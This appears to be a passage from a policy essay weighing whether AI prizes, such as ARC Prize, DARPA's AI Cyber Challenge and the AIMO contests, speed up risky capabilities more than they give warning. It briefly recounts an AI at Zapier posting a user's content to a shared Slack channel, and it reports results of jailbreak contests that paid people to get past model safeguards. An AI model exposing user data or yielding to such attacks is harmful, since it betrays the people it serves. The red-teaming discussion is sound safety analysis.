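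The ARC puzzles and games test reasoning, planning and efficiency, and AIMO's olympiad problems also test reasoning. Knoop himself compares the ARC puzzles to IQ tests. By this checklist, both contests are ordinary capabilities research. That doesn't make them harmful, but their organisers can't defend them as safety work just because they produce useful scores.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that a model could score better on many safety benchmarks just by being more capable. They collected many language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and calculated the single factor that best explained the differences between models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely followed that factor.

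A prize based on such a benchmark would mostly pay for capability. If the correlation between the safety score and general capability were 0.8, for example, capability would account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then win by training a bigger model, without working on safety.

If a dangerous skill rises with general capability, a general benchmark gives some warning of it without anyone having to publish a test of the skill itself. But the benchmark can't show whether a particular model has that skill, because developers can remove some of a model's knowledge or train it to refuse requests.

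A contest can also spread a capability that already exists. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof were closed systems and that outsiders knew little about their designs. It expected the contest to produce several open-source reimplementations by the end of the year (ARC Prize). Someone who worries about misuse would see this as a drawback, because a company that can block a customer's account has no way to recall a program people have downloaded.

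The contest probably wasn't the main route by which o1's abilities spread. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known open-weight answer to o1, came out in January 2025, and the company that built it had its own commercial and scientific reasons to do so. But the organisers clearly intended to spread those abilities, and a later contest could succeed even though this one had little effect.

### What Chollet and Knoop said about publishing AGI

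The two founders discussed their publication rule on the Dwarkesh Podcast the day the prize opened in June 2024. Knoop said they would keep the contest going until somebody put a reproducible solution in the public domain, even if somebody solved ARC privately first. Chollet agreed. "The goal is to accelerate progress towards AGI," he said, and any meaningful progress had to be public so others could build on it.

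Chollet also blamed OpenAI for delaying AGI, probably by five to ten years. He thought it had led other companies to stop publishing their research and had drawn nearly everyone into work on language models. Someone who fears AGI could agree with all of this and conclude that the secrecy was good.

Chollet called a solution "a huge milestone on the way" to AGI because it could write a program from two or three examples, though neither founder thought a winning program would itself be AGI. In its first update, ARC Prize compared a solution to the discovery of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but expected it to be much more important. By the founders' own account, the contest might make one of the most important discoveries in AI available to everyone at once.

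Knoop answered the safety objection most directly in the Sequoia interview. He called the story of a very bad outcome from superintelligence theoretical and "not grounded in empirical evidence". He thought regulators should look at what systems can and can't do and then decide what to allow, and that a pause would cut off good futures too early. He expected AGI to arrive in steps, which would give society plenty of time to adjust.

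Knoop gave a similar answer in Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize* when the host, Nathan Labenz, asked what would happen if a computer search could discover new AI designs. He predicted that the first uses of AGI would be "really, really boring", such as making office software reliable enough to run without supervision. He gave the example of an AI at Zapier, the software company he co-founded, that had posted a user's content to a Slack channel shared with a business partner.

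This approach fits badly with the contest's rules, because regulators need time between looking at a system and deciding what to do about it. Since 2025, entrants have had to publish their programs before they learn their official private scores. A dangerous program would therefore already be public when the organisers found out how good it was.

Progress has also been less gradual than Knoop expected. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in one year, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in less than nine months. Few governments can draft and pass a law that quickly. Nothing terrible followed from either result, which supports Knoop's view that an ARC solution would have fairly ordinary effects, but it is weak evidence about contests in more dangerous skills.

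Labenz worried more specifically that an entry that solved ARC with a cent's worth of computing might be too small to contain any understanding of human values, unlike a large language model such as Claude. If such a design could also pursue open-ended goals, it might not stop when it should. He hoped the winner would be a hybrid, combining a language model that understood people with a separate component for searching and reasoning.

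The results so far are closer to what Labenz hoped for. The strong 2026 entries described by Frieder and by Nguyen and Trinh use pruned language models, and Tufa Labs' entry, The Duck, is also built around a language model. The tiny networks that do well on ARC are closer to what he feared, but they only fill in coloured grids and can't act in the world. Pruning could still have removed some of a language model's understanding of values, and the contest didn't test for that.

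### Replies to the acceleration argument

Supporters of public testing say it gives early warning. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize joined OpenAI's livestream and published o3-preview's scores. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, so anyone who followed the announcement had 117 days' notice that reasoning models were improving quickly.

ARC Prize can't take credit for all 117 days, because OpenAI chose when to announce the model and reported other results on the same day. ARC Prize independently checked the model's result on a test with a long record of low scores, which made the news harder to dismiss. If OpenAI had kept the model secret, ARC Prize could not have warned anyone.

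Outside tests also reveal results that companies might leave out. Chollet said on the podcast that the big labs had tried ARC, got bad results and published nothing. A public leaderboard makes such failures easier to see, at least for models that customers can use. This helps correct exaggerated fears as well as claims.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a LessWrong post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that sharing information about what existing models can and can't do reduces risk on balance, even if it attracts more investment. One of his reasons is that nobody has yet bothered to make some easy improvements, and leaving them until models are much stronger could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. If people make them now, the resulting systems will still be fairly weak and society can learn from them.

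This argument supports publishing scores more than publishing code. Policymakers can use a score to judge roughly what a system can do, while a working program mainly helps people who want to use or improve it. The argument also assumes that somebody would make the improvement eventually. If a prize produced an idea that nobody else would have had for ten years, there would be no sudden jump to avoid, and publishing the idea would bring the improvement forward by ten years.

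The last common reply is that prizes are too small to affect timing. Prize money is tiny compared with the leading developers' budgets, and most of the documented reuse of contest work has been in open-source AI. But this reply is awkward for ARC Prize, because Knoop gave nearly the opposite reason for funding it. He told Sequoia that prizes can be "outrageously effective" when progress depends on one small idea that a single person could have and others could quickly copy. If he was right about AGI, the prize might have brought it forward by years.

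The contest results don't support the claim that prizes greatly speed up risky capabilities. The 2026 scores depended heavily on new open-weight models and extensive engineering, and no single outsider's idea seems to explain them. But ARC Prize reported in December 2024 that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI and that several large companies had begun internal efforts (ARC Prize). The contest therefore attracted more work than the size of the prize pool suggests, though nobody knows what these companies would have done without it.

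### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is a better test of the argument because the skill it rewarded is useful to attackers. It ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined because hospitals depend on vulnerable software.

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Each system had to show that a flaw existed by producing an input that triggered it, then write a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. A patch was worth up to six points and a demonstrated flaw up to two, so a system that only found flaws would have done badly. Unlike the ARC contest on Kaggle, this one allowed commercial models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest.

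Seven teams reached the final. DARPA announced in August 2025 that their systems had examined more than 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize, Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million.

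The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, but at most 61% of the real ones. The organisers could privately tell the software's maintainers about the rest, but a criminal who ran the same system would have no reason to. A patch also protects people only once they install it, which often takes months.

The low cost helps both defenders and attackers. At $152 each, a thousand similar tasks would cost $152,000, which a large software foundation or a successful criminal gang could afford. Defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one. But triggering a flaw is usually only the first step in an attack, and the contest didn't reward the later steps.

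DARPA required the seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so when the results came out, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to help put the technology to use in important software. Without this money, maintainers, many of them volunteers, would have had to learn to run seven complicated systems by themselves.

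The contest probably did little to advance what the leading companies could do. Google had announced in November 2024, nine months before the final, that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a real, previously unknown flaw in the widely used database program SQLite. The contest's larger effect was to make complete, tested systems public, with a strong emphasis on repair. Judging whether that was good overall would require knowing how many flaws defenders have since fixed with these systems and how many flaws attackers have found with them, but attackers won't publish their count.

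### Paying for misuse ideas and broken safeguards

Some contests reward people for thinking like attackers. In October 2023 OpenAI launched its Preparedness Challenge, which asked entrants to imagine they were malicious and had unrestricted access to several of its models. They had to describe an original, plausible misuse that could be catastrophic. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models and hoped to recruit some of them.

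This contest did not reward anyone for building a more capable system, so it could hardly have accelerated AI. The hazard came from the ideas in the entries, because OpenAI planned to publish novel ones. That could help other developers prepare, but it could also help someone who wanted to cause harm and didn't know how. A company can get most of the benefit by reading the entries, fixing what it can and publishing only general categories.

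Other contests pay people to get past a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop it from giving harmful help. They have attracted a lot of entrants:

| Contest | Size | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 2,800 people and 600,000 attempts | Entrants got past the defences of all three models tested |
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | 339 people and about 300,000 conversations | Four people passed all eight levels and shared $55,000 |
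| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | More than 60,000 attempts succeeded |

About 3.3% of the attempts in the Gray Swan contest succeeded. A determined attacker has a much higher chance of success because they can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.967^100, or about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, but the low success rate per attempt is still no reason to feel safe.

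These contests reveal weaknesses that already exist. The developer can often fix them before anyone publishes the details, which is harder with a new capability. The contests also train people to attack models, and a method that works on one company's model may work on another's. Prize money at least gives those people a reason to report what they find.

### Days of acceleration against days of warning

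A simple model can show when a prize in a dangerous skill would be worthwhile. Let A be the number of days by which the prize brings the skill forward. Let G be the number of days earlier that defenders learn it is coming, and u the chance that they act on the news. Bringing the skill forward takes A days away from everyone's preparation, and an earlier warning adds G days if defenders use them. On average,

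change in preparation time = u × G − A.

Suppose the prize adds 1% to the work on the skill for one year, and progress is proportional to work. Then A is 1% of 365 days, or about 4 days. Suppose also that the contest gives 60 days of extra warning and that defenders have a 25% chance of acting on it. The expected useful warning is then 15 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Acceleration | Useful warning | Change in preparation |
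|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 days | 15 days | +11 days |
| The result tells defenders nothing new | 4 days | 0 days | −4 days |
| Defenders always act | 4 days | 60 days | +56 days |
| The prize adds 10% to the work | 37 days | 15 days | −22 days |
| The prize brings the skill forward by six months | 180 days | 15 days | −165 days |

These numbers are invented, but they show that whether a prize could do serious harm depends on the acceleration, A. If A is four days, defenders lose only four days, even if the warning is useless. If A is six months, 60 days of warning can't make up for it, even if defenders always act. A is also the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on when the skill would have appeared without the prize.

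Prizes probably speed up the leading developers only slightly, since a contest's money and labour are tiny compared with what those developers already use. The effect could be much larger for open-source programs, where a contest may attract a good share of all the people working on a problem. The same prize could therefore help people prepare for what a big company might do, but leave them less prepared for what a criminal could do with a downloaded program.

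The model does not account for the repair tools a prize can produce. The AI Cyber Challenge gave defenders such tools as well as a warning, which made each day of preparation more useful. The model also gives every day equal value, although an extra week matters far more to someone who needs to install a patch than to someone trying to pass a law.

### Releasing results without releasing everything

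Organisers can keep much of a prize's value as a warning and reduce the spread of risky methods by announcing what the winning entry could do and how much it cost to run, without releasing the program. A few independent researchers would check the program privately. Rivals would still learn that the task was possible, which might encourage them to try it, but they would have to work out the method themselves.

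A contest in finding security flaws could also delay the public release of its winning systems. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Maintainers of important software could similarly get the winning systems 90 days before everyone else and use them to find and fix flaws. If the systems cost $152 per task, maintainers could check a lot of software in that time.

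Delaying release suits a contest like DARPA's because defenders have a definite job to do first. It would achieve much less for the ARC puzzles, where nobody needs to patch anything before a better puzzle-solver comes out, and it would slow the sharing that ARC Prize exists to promote.

For the most dangerous skills, private reporting makes more sense than a public contest. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could reliably get past its models' safeguards on a set of biology questions. It vetted applicants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The public learned about the test and its prize, but not what entrants found.

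When results are kept secret, outsiders can't check them, and a company that controls the report can leave out its failures. An organiser could reduce this problem by giving the full results to a government body or another independent group, and by publishing the number of entrants and whether anyone succeeded. It should settle these rules before the contest opens, because a winner who wants publicity and a sponsor who wants silence would have reason to dispute them afterwards.

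ARC Prize could fairly easily adopt a mild form of review before release. It already has a private test, so it could run entries first and ask reviewers to look for unexpected abilities before the code became public. They would nearly always find nothing, and the release would go ahead. However, a team could see its score and then refuse to publish, as MindsAI did in 2024. To prevent this, the organisers could require every team to deposit its code in advance, with an open licence that would take effect after the review.

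### Prizes for safety research

A prize can also pay for safety research. In the 2026 AIMO Interpretability Challenge, entrants had to work out whether a model had solved a mathematics problem by sound reasoning or by a shortcut that would fail on a slightly different problem. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and entrants could examine the model's internal signals as well as its answers.

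Štefánik and colleagues rewrote olympiad problems as templates. In one template, the side lengths of a triangle become variables, and a short program calculates the right answer for any suitable lengths. If a model solves the original problem but gets most of the altered versions wrong, its first answer counts as "not robust". The entrant's program has to predict whether the first answer is robust without seeing the altered versions. The organisers set aside 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for the test.

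The task looks difficult but possible. In early tests, the organisers' first simple program, which reads one of the model's internal signals, was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second program, which uses signs of the model's confidence as it reasons, reached 69%, with a spread of about 10 points between tests. Both figures come from a single small model. A reliable method would help someone choose between two models with the same score when one might fail in real use.

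The organisers were still waiting for a sponsor to confirm a $500 prize for the winner of each of the two tracks, while that year's main AIMO contest had $2.2 million in prizes. They expected 20 to 40 good entries, compared with more than 4,000 teams in the main contest.

They were more generous with computing power. A team could apply for up to 10,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, worth $30,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, or 60 times the prize. This may be a sensible way to fund research that few people could otherwise afford, but it is unlikely to attract as much attention as a large cash prize.

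Even this contest has a dual purpose. According to its website, the wider project will "accelerate progress in future AIMO years and in AI as a whole" (Štefánik and colleagues). A method that detects shortcuts could help a developer train a model not to use them, which would make the model more reliable and better at mathematics. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist, the organisers would have to explain why the safety benefit is larger than the gain in capability.

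The organisers could collect some evidence on this. After the workshop they planned for 11 December 2026, other researchers could test how much the winning methods help in picking the more reliable of two existing models, and how much they help in training a new model to a higher AIMO score. A method that helped a lot with picking models but little with training them would deserve a safety prize. A method that mainly raised the AIMO score would belong in the main contest, which already has plenty of money.
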